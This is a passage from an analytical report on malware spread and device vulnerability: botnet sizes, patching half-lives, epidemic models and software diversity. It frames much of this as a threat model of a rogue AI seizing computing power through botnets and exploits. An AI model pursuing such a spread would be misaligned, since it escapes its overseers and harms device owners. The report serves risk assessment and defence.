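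Aisuru is an older botnet that XLab attributes to the same group as Kimwolf. Early Kimwolf packages contained copies of Aisuru, and a server that XLab examined in December installed both. The best available figure for Aisuru's size is the internet company Cloudflare's estimate of "millions" of devices, which XLab cites.

The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) counts more than three million devices in Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, as of March 2026. It lists video recorders, web cameras and routers as typical victims. Adding Kimwolf's two million devices to Aisuru's "millions", for a sum of at least four million, would count many devices twice, since XLab found both botnets on the same devices.

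Authorities in three countries moved against the four botnets that month, and an arrest followed in May. But *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version of Kimwolf had already been running since February and was still active in August.

### Infected before they are sold

BADBOX 2.0 is larger than Kimwolf and did not need to spread. Google, which sued its operators, says the botnet included more than ten million uncertified Android devices that were sold with the malware already installed. Red Hot Cyber lists tablets, set-top boxes and digital projectors among them. By March 2025, a joint operation had cut 500,000 devices off from their control servers, but the FBI later reported that the botnet was growing again as people bought more infected products.

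The growth formula doesn't apply to a botnet like this, because its devices don't have to infect each other. The botnet grows as fast as shops can sell the products. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes a comparable box called Superbox, on sale through Walmart and Best Buy for about $400, that relays strangers' traffic over its owner's connection.

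BADBOX's operators were still at large in January 2026. Qurium (2026) writes that legal and technical attempts to shut down the botnet had failed, and that from late 2025 other groups were getting in through the same back doors. A back door therefore makes a device vulnerable to more people than those who installed it.

More such botnets were reported in 2026. In June, Krebs on Security reported on Popa, which had used millions of television boxes over four years. In November, The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reported another with over 100,000 active devices a day. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) described 1.3 million boxes infected by their manufacturer, Videostrong. Videostrong sold access to the boxes to criminal groups, which also got their software onto devices in other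 ways. Google expected that taking down those groups' servers would cut them off from at least ten million more devices. These included karaoke machines, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

These numbers can't be added together, because the same box may belong to several botnets. But Google gives figures of ten million both for BADBOX and for the groups behind XCPE, so there are probably at least ten million insecure Android devices in people's homes. Cutting a box off from its control server doesn't fix the security hole that let the malware's owners in.

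### How researchers count, and why their counts disagree

The network telescope that recorded Mirai covered about one IPv4 address in 900. A device that sent five probes per second for 20 minutes would hit it six or seven times on average, so the telescope would miss few active scanners. But a telescope can't detect a botnet that doesn't probe random addresses. Kimwolf could have infected millions of boxes through proxy networks without sending any probes to a telescope.

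Internet-wide scans contact every IPv4 address and record what answers. They can find vulnerable devices before anybody infects them, but they miss devices behind home routers. They can also miss infected devices, because Mirai closed the services it had used to get in. A full scan often takes more than a day, and by then some devices have new addresses. Some apparently vulnerable devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

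Decoys also miss some attacks, because each one attracts only those that work on the kind of device it imitates. An earlier study using decoys placed 10 percent of Hajime's devices in Brazil, while Herwig and colleagues, who contacted copies of Hajime directly, placed 52.5 percent there. Part of the difference may reflect a real change, since the decoy study was about a year older.

Researchers get a sinkhole count by taking over one of a botnet's control addresses and recording which devices report to it. XLab did this with Kimwolf in December 2025. It saw 1.36 million internet addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December, with 2.7 million different addresses over the three days. More of the botnet reported to XLab on 4 December because someone else had shut down other control servers. After the operators switched to new servers, XLab saw only about 200,000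 addresses a day, because most of the botnet was now reporting elsewhere.

All these methods except direct contact count addresses. A device whose address changes can be counted several times, as in the Code Red counts, and devices are counted as one where many customers share an address. Herwig and colleagues could measure both effects because each copy of Hajime has its own cryptographic key. Over ten days in March 2018, they found four addresses for every three copies in Brazil, but 20 copies for every address in South Korea.

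Key counts are also misleading over long periods, because a device gets a new key each time Hajime reinfects it. The study collected 10.5 million keys in four months but never observed more than 95,746 active copies at once.

Two counts of the Mirai botnet from the same telescope differ by a factor of 92. The telescope received Mirai's probes from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, but when the researchers counted only the addresses scanning at the start of each hour, they never found more than about 600,000. Using the larger count as the number of infected devices would put their density at one address in 78 instead of one in 7,000.

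Synthient's figures for Kimwolf show a smaller gap, with 12 million addresses a week for some two million devices. The six million vulnerable addresses Synthient found in IPIDEA's network could therefore also belong to far fewer than six million devices. How much a rogue AI could run at one time depends on the number of devices online at once. The total over several months is a better guide to how many devices it could eventually reach, but only if each device is counted once.

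### Reinfection and competition

Restarting a Mirai-infected device removed the infection but left the factory password unchanged. With 250,000 devices each sending five probes per second, every address on the internet would receive a probe about once an hour. If each probe had a one in six chance of guessing the login, a restarted device would be reinfected after about six hours on average.

Hajime's population turned over at a similar pace. In March 2018, half of its copies disappeared within 5.6 hours of first appearing. About 2,000 copies vanished and 2,000 new ones appeared every 20 minutes, enough to replace the whole botnet in under seven hours. Herwig and colleagues suspect that restarts and reinfections cause much of this turnover, but these can't be the whole explanation. Home routers restart less often in rich countries than in poor ones, yet copies in the United States disappeared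 sooner than those in Brazil or India.

Reinfection changes the mathematics of an outbreak. If restarted devices go straight back into the vulnerable pool instead of becoming immune, the infected share a follows

da/dt = K a (1 − a) − c a,

where K is the growth rate and c the removal rate, here the rate of restarts. Infections and restarts balance when

a = 1 − c/K = 1 − 1/R.

With a reproduction number R of 4, three quarters of the vulnerable devices are infected at any time, or 750,000 in a pool of a million, as long as they stay vulnerable. Halving the pool lowers R to 2, so half of the remaining 500,000 devices are infected. The botnet thus shrinks by two thirds, to 250,000. Malware that survives a restart lowers c and makes a botnet larger. Hajime's operator apparently added such a feature in late March 2018. Synthient recommends wiping or destroying television boxes infected with Kimwolf.

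A restarted device goes to whichever botnet finds it first. Mirai tried to keep its devices by shutting down rival malware and closing the login it had used, and Hajime also blocked several ways in. After someone published Mirai's code at the end of September 2016, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 unconnected groups of control servers, which suggests many competing operators. By mid-October, newer groups had overtaken the original botnet. Some rivals attacked each other directly, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers in the study.

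Groups with better software did not reliably outcompete the others. One group kept adding passwords to its program but ranked only 19th of 33 by the number of lookups its servers received, while the top group's program showed no sign of development. This competition limits the size of each botnet much more than it limits the total number of infected devices.

A rogue AI would find many vulnerable devices already infected and would have to remove the existing malware or share the device with it, as Aisuru and Kimwolf do. It might also take over an entire botnet. In January 2026, Krebs on Security reported on a screenshot that appeared to show that Kimwolf's operators had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. If the screenshot was genuine, that break-in may have given them access to millions of devices without having to find and infect each one, though most would be thin devices.

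### The outbreaks compared

Researchers know reasonably well how many devices were vulnerable to the older worms, because those worms infected nearly all of them. For the newer botnets, the number of infected devices is only a lower limit on the number of vulnerable ones.

| Outbreak | Vulnerable pool | Share infected | Doubling time | What limited growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | about 359,000 | nearly all | 23 to 26 minutes | few servers left to infect, then a built-in stop at midnight |
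| Slammer, 2003 | at least 75,000 | over 90% in ten minutes | 6 to 9 seconds | congestion from its own traffic, then few machines left |
| Witty, 2004 | about 12,000 | most in 45 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes, calculated | few machines left; it also damaged its hosts |
| Mirai, August to September 2016 | at least 200,000 to 300,000 | unknown | 75 minutes on average over 20 hours, but about 8 hours after the initial jump | slow scanning, password guessing, restarts |
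| Mirai with router flaw, November 2016 | at least 600,000 | unknown | not measured | patching by internet providers |
| Hajime with MikroTik flaw, March 2018 | at least 93,000 | unknown | doubled once, in about a day | probably few new routers left; constant turnover |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | over 2 million | unknown | not measured | access to home networks through proxy companies |
| BADBOX 2.0, to April 2025 | over 10 million | infected before sale | does not apply | sales of infected products |

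## How fast do security holes open and close, and how much does patching slow a spread?

The density of vulnerable devices jumps when somebody works out how to exploit a flaw in common software, and it falls as owners install the patch, which can take weeks or years.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a machine. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed one called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The WannaCry worm used it in May and the NotPetya worm in June. For anyone who downloaded EternalBlue, the density of machines open to this attack rose overnight from zero to the share of Windows computers that still lacked the month-old patch, even though the machines themselves were no weaker than in March.

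### Elite exploits

Many flaws are useless to a fast worm because exploiting them requires the victim to click on something or gives the intruder only limited control. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) define an "elite exploit" as one that lets an attacker run code on a remote machine with at least administrator rights, needs no action by the victim, and works on more than ten million systems.

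If outsiders could reach ten million vulnerable systems over IPv4, one address in 430 would be vulnerable, 28 times the density of machines vulnerable to Code Red. Infections by a worm with Code Red's scan rate would then double every 50 seconds instead of every 23 minutes. Firewalls and home routers hide many machines, but even if only a tenth of the ten million were reachable, infections would double about every eight minutes.

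Halstead and Righetti argue that developing such an exploit is by far the hardest step in building a destructive worm. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security has since improved, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Two major worms appeared within about two months of the NSA's exploits leaking, which supports the argument. But states were behind both worms, so this is weak evidence of what a lone hacker could have done with the same exploit.

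Their risk model estimates how many groups could build such a worm, how many of those would release it, and how much damage it would do. It sorts potential attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to around five leading states. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. The survey compared a world without further AI progress with one in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work with AI. By default, it assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that the model had no safeguards.

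In the second world, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The risk model, which counts only the first major worm of the year, gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion. For comparison, Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

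The authors treat these numbers as rough orders of magnitude because the sample was small and the evidence patchy. They and the respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but the respondents had read a draft of the study before answering, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. They disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level groups are.

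The study covers destructive worms that people release and that cannot rewrite themselves, so its damage figures don't apply to a rogue AI trying to gain computing power. Its argument about elite exploits applies better. An agent that could develop such an exploit would find a much higher density of vulnerable devices than one that had to rely on old flaws and weak passwords.

### How fast owners patch

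The flaw that Code Red used had been public for a month when the worm broke out on 19 July 2001. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore et al. checked 10,000 addresses chosen at random from their list of the worm's victims to see whether the servers were patched. In the last week of July, the number of patched servers rose by only about 1.5 percent a day, although the news media were warning that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share jumped from 32 to 64 percent only when the worm returned. By mid-August, the share was 66 percent in Britain, 60 percent in the United States and 13 percent in China. Moore et al. concluded that stopping worms would take more than patching.

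In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) tracked how quickly administrators fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts web traffic. He regularly checked 891 web servers that had used the program, starting on 30 July 2002, the day the flaw became public. Administrators had fixed 23 percent of the servers after one week and less than a third after two weeks. Then patching almost stopped. Nearly 60 percent of the servers were still vulnerable in mid-September, when a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw. The worm set off a second wave of patching, and the vulnerable share fell towards about 33 percent.

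The curve for the first four weeks fits the formula

V = 36 e^(−0.11t) + 60,

where V is the percentage of vulnerable servers and t the number of days. The first term describes administrators who patched quickly, halving the number still to be patched about every six days. The 60 describes administrators who, as far as anyone could tell from that month, were never going to patch.

Patching speed depended heavily on who ran the server. After 27 days, 71 percent of servers at the smallest operators were still vulnerable, compared with 15 percent at one large hosting company. Administrators had fixed 70 percent of the servers that were already running the latest version of OpenSSL, but none of those running the oldest versions. They could also have easily worked around the problem by switching off an outdated protocol that almost nobody needed, but no more than ten did. Rescorla thinks most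 didn't know it would help.

Another OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014. It let outsiders read a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys, but did not directly give them control of the machine. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. Two days later the figure was 11.5 percent, so administrators had closed the hole on between about half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and in early June 3.1 percent were still vulnerable.

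Heartbleed's enormous publicity probably sped up patching, although Durumeric and colleagues could not isolate its effect. Progress also depended heavily on a few companies, because ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable servers on the internet. When several of those networks patched within a day or so in late April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent. The researchers then warned the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers in two waves, and those in the first wave patched 47 percent more often than those not yet warned.

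Even so, attacks on Heartbleed began within 24 hours, before many sites had patched. WannaCry's victims had two months to patch. In the OpenSSL and Heartbleed cases, nearly everyone who was going to patch without a further scare had done so within that time. Yet WannaCry infected enough unpatched machines to cause about $1 billion of damage in the seven hours before an accidental kill switch stopped it.

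### Patching in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 edition of telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of security breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations and counted only vulnerabilities listed in a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent.

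*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of only nine days from detecting a hole to closing it, based on data that the security company Qualys supplied for the DBIR. Verizon's own median probably runs until an organisation has fixed its last affected machine, while Qualys counts each hole on each machine separately. Qualys's method is more useful for estimating density, because every machine that still has the hole is a possible host.

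Four weeks after a flaw entered the government catalogue, 35 percent of the holes in the Qualys data were still open, compared with 27 percent the year before. That implies a half-life of about three weeks. About 9 percent seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. The number of holes grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years, much faster than patching slowed, although some of that growth may come from Qualys checking more machines. Abbasi concludes that companies need automated patching, which Qualys has an interest in selling, but the figures don't depend on that conclusion.

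For an agent that can use many different exploits, the number of holes open at once matters more than how quickly owners patch any one of them. The average count is the number of new holes per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If new holes appear twice as fast and owners take just as long to patch them, twice as many will be open at any time.

These figures come from organisations with IT staff. Many household devices never receive an update, because the manufacturer has stopped issuing them or never did. A hole in such a device closes only when somebody throws the device away. If owners replace their routers every seven years on average, at a constant rate, the half-life of a hole in an unsupported model is nearly five years.

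Attackers have become faster. The average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch was released. This average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the exploited share of newly disclosed flaws at 0.8 percent in 2025, eight times the share in 2022.

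AI explains little of this so far. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws.

### Adding patching to the spread model

The logistic model of a worm outbreak leaves out patching, and the version with a removal rate removes only infected machines. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) added the patching of machines the worm has not yet reached. Their model, called the two-factor model, also lets the growth rate fall as the worm's traffic congests the network.

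Let N be the number of vulnerable machines at the start, S the number still vulnerable and uninfected, I the number currently infected, and J the number the worm has ever infected. Then

dS/dt = −K S I / N − m S J / N,

dI/dt = K S I / N − c I,

K = K₀ (1 − I/N)³.

As before, c is the removal rate, and K₀ is the initial growth rate. The term with m describes patching, which speeds up as J grows because more people hear about the worm. The last equation describes congestion, and it is a strong assumption, since K falls to an eighth of K₀ once half of the machines are infected.

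The number of infected machines rises only while S/N is greater than c/K, so owners can end an outbreak without patching every machine. This condition is the earlier threshold for the reproduction number, with S in place of N.

Unlike the logistic model, this model can reproduce the fall in Code Red's activity during its last few hours on 19 July, given suitable values for K₀, m and c. It also implies that the worm had infected about 60 percent of the vulnerable servers online by 19:00 Universal Time, whereas Staniford and colleagues had concluded that it had infected almost all of them by then.

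But the fit is weak evidence that patching slowed Code Red that day. Zou and colleagues chose the model's values to match the outbreak, so congestion and patching could have contributed in quite different proportions. Activity also fell between about four and eight in the evening on the US East Coast, when many people were switching off their office computers. Restarting a machine removed Code Red but left the hole open, while the model treats every machine that becomes inactive as immune. Extending the survey of victims backwards suggests that owners patched only 20 to 30 percent of the infected servers in the five days after the outbreak, so they can't have patched very many in the first few hours.

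### A 30-day half-life against four outbreaks

A simpler calculation shows when patching during an outbreak can make a difference. Suppose a million machines share a flaw and one of them has a worm. Owners patch half of the remaining uninfected machines every 30 days, a little slower than the organisations in the Qualys data, and nobody cleans infected machines. Unlike in the two-factor model, the patching rate stays constant whatever the worm does.

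Let i be the infected share, s the share still vulnerable and uninfected, K the growth rate and p the patch rate. Then

di/dt = K s i,

ds/dt = −K s i − p s.

Adding the two equations gives d(i + s)/dt = −p s. Since K s is also the growth rate of ln i, the quantity i + s + (p/K) ln i stays constant throughout the outbreak. Comparing its value at the start with its value at the end, when s is zero, gives

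share of machines patched in time = (D/H) × ln F,

where D is the worm's initial doubling time, H the patch half-life and F the number of machines the worm eventually infects. For a large outbreak, ln F is between about 12 and 14. What matters is therefore how the doubling time compares with the half-life.

| Doubling time without patching | Machines infected if patching starts with the outbreak | Machines infected if patching starts 60 days earlier |
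|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 997,000 | 247,000 |
| 6 hours | 886,000 | 151,000 |
| 1 day | 559,000 | 1,700 |
| 5 days | 400 | 4 |

Against the ten-minute worm, patching during the outbreak protects about 3,000 machines out of a million, while patching for 60 days beforehand protects three quarters of them. Patching during the outbreak is enough by itself against the worm that doubles every five days, because owners patch the vulnerable machines before the worm can find them. At a doubling time of about 1.1 days, owners patch half of the machines in time.

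Faster patching protects more machines, but it would not have stopped the worms of the early 2000s. If owners patched half of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, they would save half of a population of one million from any worm that took at least 55 minutes to double its infections. Code Red doubled about every 23 minutes, so patching at that rate from the start of the outbreak would have protected only about a fifth of its victims. People could not have installed patches fast enough to help against Slammer once it was released.

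In the last column of the table, patching limits the spread in two ways. After 60 days only 250,000 vulnerable machines remain, and a worm that searches at random takes four times as long to double because its probes succeed a quarter as often. An agent that spends most of its time breaking in and copying its weights would face the same drop in targets, but its doubling time would increase less.

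In practice, patching also levels off instead of continuing at a constant half-life, so it slows a spread less. If 60 percent of owners never patch, the share still unpatched in the first weeks after the OpenSSL flaw, even the five-day worm infects most of their 600,000 machines in about half a year. Stopping it then also requires cleaning or disconnecting infected machines.

Cleaning makes early patching more valuable. If infected machines are cleaned after five days on average, the worm that doubles every day has a reproduction number of 3.5 when nobody has patched, and that number falls below one after about 54 days of patching. The worm dies out after a few infections if those 54 days come before the outbreak, but if patching starts only after the first infection, the worm has infected most of the vulnerable machines by then.

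### AI on both sides

AI can raise the density of vulnerable devices by finding flaws and writing exploits, or lower it by finding flaws for defenders to fix. During GovAI's survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, leading models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. That weakness changed in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

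In GovAI's survey, the median expert expected AI to give a quarter of moderately skilled hackers an elite exploit in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are too late. They did not test Mythos themselves, and they don't think the threshold has been met, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos would meet it.

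Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. GovAI had asked survey respondents about a similar policy, under which trusted defenders would get an unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months would be long enough.

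Those doubts seem justified. With a half-life of 30 days, four months of patching would leave about 6 percent of machines vulnerable, but only if the patch were ready on the first day. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and test it before anyone can install it. And if owners behaved as they did after the OpenSSL flaw, more than half of the machines would still be vulnerable after four months, however early the patch came out.

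AI speeds up finding flaws far more easily than it speeds up installing patches. Defenders need both, while an attacker with a working exploit can use it at once. Reviewers are already struggling to keep up with AI-generated reports of flaws, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that closed under the load, including one run by the makers of cURL, a common data-transfer tool. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) advises companies to prepare for an influx of patches.

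The advantage could still shift to defenders over time. If developers use AI to remove flaws before they release a program, users won't have to patch them. Automatic updates would shorten the wait for fixes to the flaws that get through. Neither helps with devices already in use that will never receive another update. Every new flaw discovered in those devices adds to the density of vulnerable devices until their owners replace them.

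### The cost of hurried patching

Patches can break things, so administrators have a reason to wait. The OpenSSL developers' first fix in July 2002 contained safety checks that shut down the whole program when they failed, which gave attackers an easy way to crash a server. A corrected version released on 8 August was so rushed that some administrators could not build it, and another followed the next day. By the end of Rescorla's study, only 19 percent of the servers were running the 9 August version.

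A faulty update can cause widespread damage. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The update was meant to help the company's software recognise new attacks, not to patch a flaw, but an urgent patch sent to every machine at once carries the same risk. If AI makes more patches necessary, administrators will have less time to test each one.

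Rescorla suspected that many administrators waited to patch a flaw until somebody was exploiting it, and he thought this reasonable. Attacks then came two months after the patch on average, so an administrator could let others discover a faulty update first and still patch in time. Many attacks now begin before the patch exists, so systems remain exposed while administrators test it. If a worm doubles in minutes, an administrator who waits for the first sign of an attack will almost certainly patch too late.

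## Does a variety of devices protect a network?

Patching lowers the density of vulnerable devices after somebody has found a flaw, but variety can lower it beforehand, because a flaw in one program exposes only the devices that run it.

### The monoculture argument

In farming, a monoculture is a crop of a single variety, which one disease can wipe out. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then had well over 90 percent of the personal computer market. They argued that the Slammer and Nimda worms had spread so fast because any target was very likely to be running the software they attacked. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that also works on the spares. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to stop any operating system from running on more than half of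 the computers in a critical industry or in government itself.

Such a cap would have slowed the worms of the time without stopping them. With half as many vulnerable servers, Code Red would have doubled about every 50 minutes and could still have reached nearly all of them within a day. Witty's reproduction number was at least 60, so pushing it below one would have required spreading its victims over more than 60 unrelated products. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monocultures "accurate but irrelevant". Bradner calculated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but could think of no more than three realistic choices.

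Variety also limits the worst outbreaks more than it lowers the average number of infections. Suppose ten products replace one, and each is as likely to have a serious flaw in a given year as the old one was. Outbreaks would be ten times as common and a tenth of the size, so the total number of infections would stay the same unless the smaller populations brought the reproduction number close to one. Geer and colleagues mainly wanted to keep society from losing all its computers at once, which variety does help prevent. But an agent that could exploit all ten flaws would gain about as many machines as before.

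Other critics pointed to the costs. With two systems, staff have to watch for flaws in both, as RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected. Writing a second version of a program costs about 70 to 80 percent as much as the first, according to Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006), in *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he argues that one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each less well. He adds that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, and that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. But Storm is a poor test of whether these differences protect computers, because it spread mainly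 by tricking people into opening email attachments, and many computers escaped only because nobody opened one.

Whether variety helps depends partly on the kind of attack. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to give all its desktop computers virtually the same software, and it asked a group of experts about the risks. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports that the group recommended going ahead. They believed, without data to confirm it, that most attacks exploited careless settings, which experts can avoid by preparing one configuration for everyone. They also warned that attackers would then turn to flaws in the software, which are more dangerous when every computer runs the same software. Uniform settings help only if the settings are good, as Mirai showed by exploiting the same few passwords that manufacturers had given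 huge numbers of devices.

For software flaws, the experts recommended artificial diversity, which Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) had proposed earlier. Each computer runs the same program but arranges it differently in memory, so an exploit that depends on one arrangement usually fails on the others. Microsoft built this into Windows Vista, and CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt vindicated. Artificial diversity is much cheaper than maintaining several operating systems, but an attack can still succeed by chance, and a failed attack often crashes the program.

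### How many flaws do different systems share?

Using more than one product helps only if the products have different flaws. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,887 flaws reported in 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2010. After excluding flaws in optional applications and flaws that an outsider could not exploit over a network, it found that more than half of the 55 possible pairs of systems shared at most one of the remaining flaws.

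Related systems shared many more. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 had 81 of these flaws in common, three quarters of those in Windows 2003. One flaw affected nine of the 11 systems because it lay in the design of a communication protocol that they all use. It allowed an attacker to disrupt a machine but not to take it over.

Han, Gao and Deng found a similar pattern in application software in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. Of 2,627 database entries for flaws published in 2007, 2,037 each concerned only one product. Only 29 distinct flaws affected several products that did the same job. Running one product on different operating systems gave much less protection than running different products, because more than 80 percent of the products that ran on several systems probably had the same flaw on each.

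However, the code needed to exploit the flaw usually differed from system to system. A worm with fixed code written for one system would therefore fail on another that had the same flaw. An AI that can rewrite its attack could exploit the flaw on both, so some of the variety that stopped older worms would only delay it.

### Giving neighbours different software

Organisations have few products to choose from, so it matters which machine gets which. In *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, O'Donnell and Sethu (2004) treat choosing software for each machine as a map-colouring problem, in which neighbouring countries should have different colours. The machines are the countries, the software packages are the colours, and two machines are neighbours if one can attack the other directly.

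In a ring of 100 computers where each can reach only its two neighbors, a worm can infect all 100 if they all run the program it exploits. If each computer runs one of two programs at random, a worm that starts on a vulnerable computer infects about three on average before computers running the other program block it on both sides. If the two programs alternate around the ring, the worm infects only the computer it starts on. About half of the computers are vulnerable in both mixed rings, so the difference comes from their placement.

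Real networks have too many connections for a few programs to be assigned so that connected machines always run different ones. Using a map of IPv6 routes and a randomly generated network, O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) found that even assigning programs to machines at random made it harder for a worm to keep spreading, and planning the assignment made it harder still. But a worm that scans the whole internet can attack any machine directly, so only the share of machines running each program matters. Planning the assignment also doesn't help against an agent that can attack every program in use.

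Somebody also has to persuade owners to use different software. In *Software diversity*, Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012) model two owners who share a vulnerability and can each switch to another product. If switching costs half as much as the risk of sharing a vulnerability, each owner in the model's mixed equilibrium has a 75 percent chance of keeping the same product, hoping that the other will switch. They conclude that owners need some coordination as well as a choice of products. In the 2011 figures they use, Windows ran on 91 percent of desktop computers and two other systems on 6 and 3 percent. By one standard measure, that is only as diverse as 1.2 equally popular systems.

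### Networks with a few highly connected machines

Machines also vary in how many others they can infect. In a scale-free network, most machines have few connections and a small number, called hubs, have very many. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed that a worm can survive in such a network at a much lower infection rate than in one where all machines have about the same number of connections.

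Let k be a machine's number of connections and λ the rate at which an infection passes along one connection, divided by the removal rate. When λ is small, it is roughly the chance that an infected machine infects a given neighbour before somebody cleans it. Cleaned machines become vulnerable again, as in the reinfection model for botnets. The worm persists if λ is above the threshold

λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩,

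where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of connections and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. The square appears because a machine with ten times as many connections is ten times as likely to catch the worm, and can then pass it to ten times as many others. If all machines have the same number of connections, the threshold is simply 1/k.

Suppose a network has 9,900 machines with four connections each and 100 hubs with 200 each, all connected at random. The average number of connections is about six, but the average of its square, ⟨k²⟩, is 416, so the threshold is only 0.014. The table compares ways of protecting this network.

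| Network | Threshold λc |
|---|---|
| 10,000 machines with about six connections each | 0.17 |
| 9,900 ordinary machines and 100 hubs | 0.0143 |
| The same, with 100 random machines protected | 0.0145 |
| The same, with the 100 hubs protected | 0.33 |

Protecting the hubs raises the threshold more than twentyfold, partly because it also cuts a third of the ordinary machines' connections. Defenders who chose machines at random would have to protect about 96 percent of them to get the same result.

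In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated protecting machines at random and protecting the best-connected ones first, with λ at 0.25. In a network without hubs, the infection disappeared once they had protected about 38 percent of the machines at random. In a scale-free network, protecting the best-connected 16 percent was enough, whereas random protection would have had to cover every machine.

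That last result is exact only for an infinitely large network, where the threshold of a scale-free network is zero. In a finite network, the threshold falls very slowly as the network grows. By their formula, it is about 0.048 for a million machines and 0.032 for a billion, and randomly protecting about 81 percent of the million machines would work. The model also predicts that a worm just above the threshold infects few machines. At a λ of 0.065, a lasting infection affects only about 1 percent of a large network.

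### Which worms fit the hub model

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared their model with records of 814 computer viruses reported between 1996 and 2000. These viruses spread through files that people exchanged, and many survived for months at very low levels, as the model predicts. They also wrote that nobody had ever observed exponential growth in a virus outbreak. In July 2001, the year their paper came out, Code Red grew exponentially because it scanned random addresses instead of following people's contacts.

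Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), compared four networks that real outbreaks had used. Slammer, and Nimda when it scanned for web servers, could reach almost any address directly, so there were no hubs to protect. ILoveYou, a virus that needed people to open an email, spread through address books, and protecting the best-connected 10 percent of users in that network would have prevented an epidemic. Klez spread among people who had recently exchanged email, and preventing an epidemic there would have required protecting the best-connected 87 percent.

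Hubs therefore matter for some email viruses, but much less than the pure scale-free model suggests. Researchers also disagree about how well email fits that model. Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002) found in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* that the email network they measured was scale-free, but neither of the two in Balthrop and colleagues' study was.

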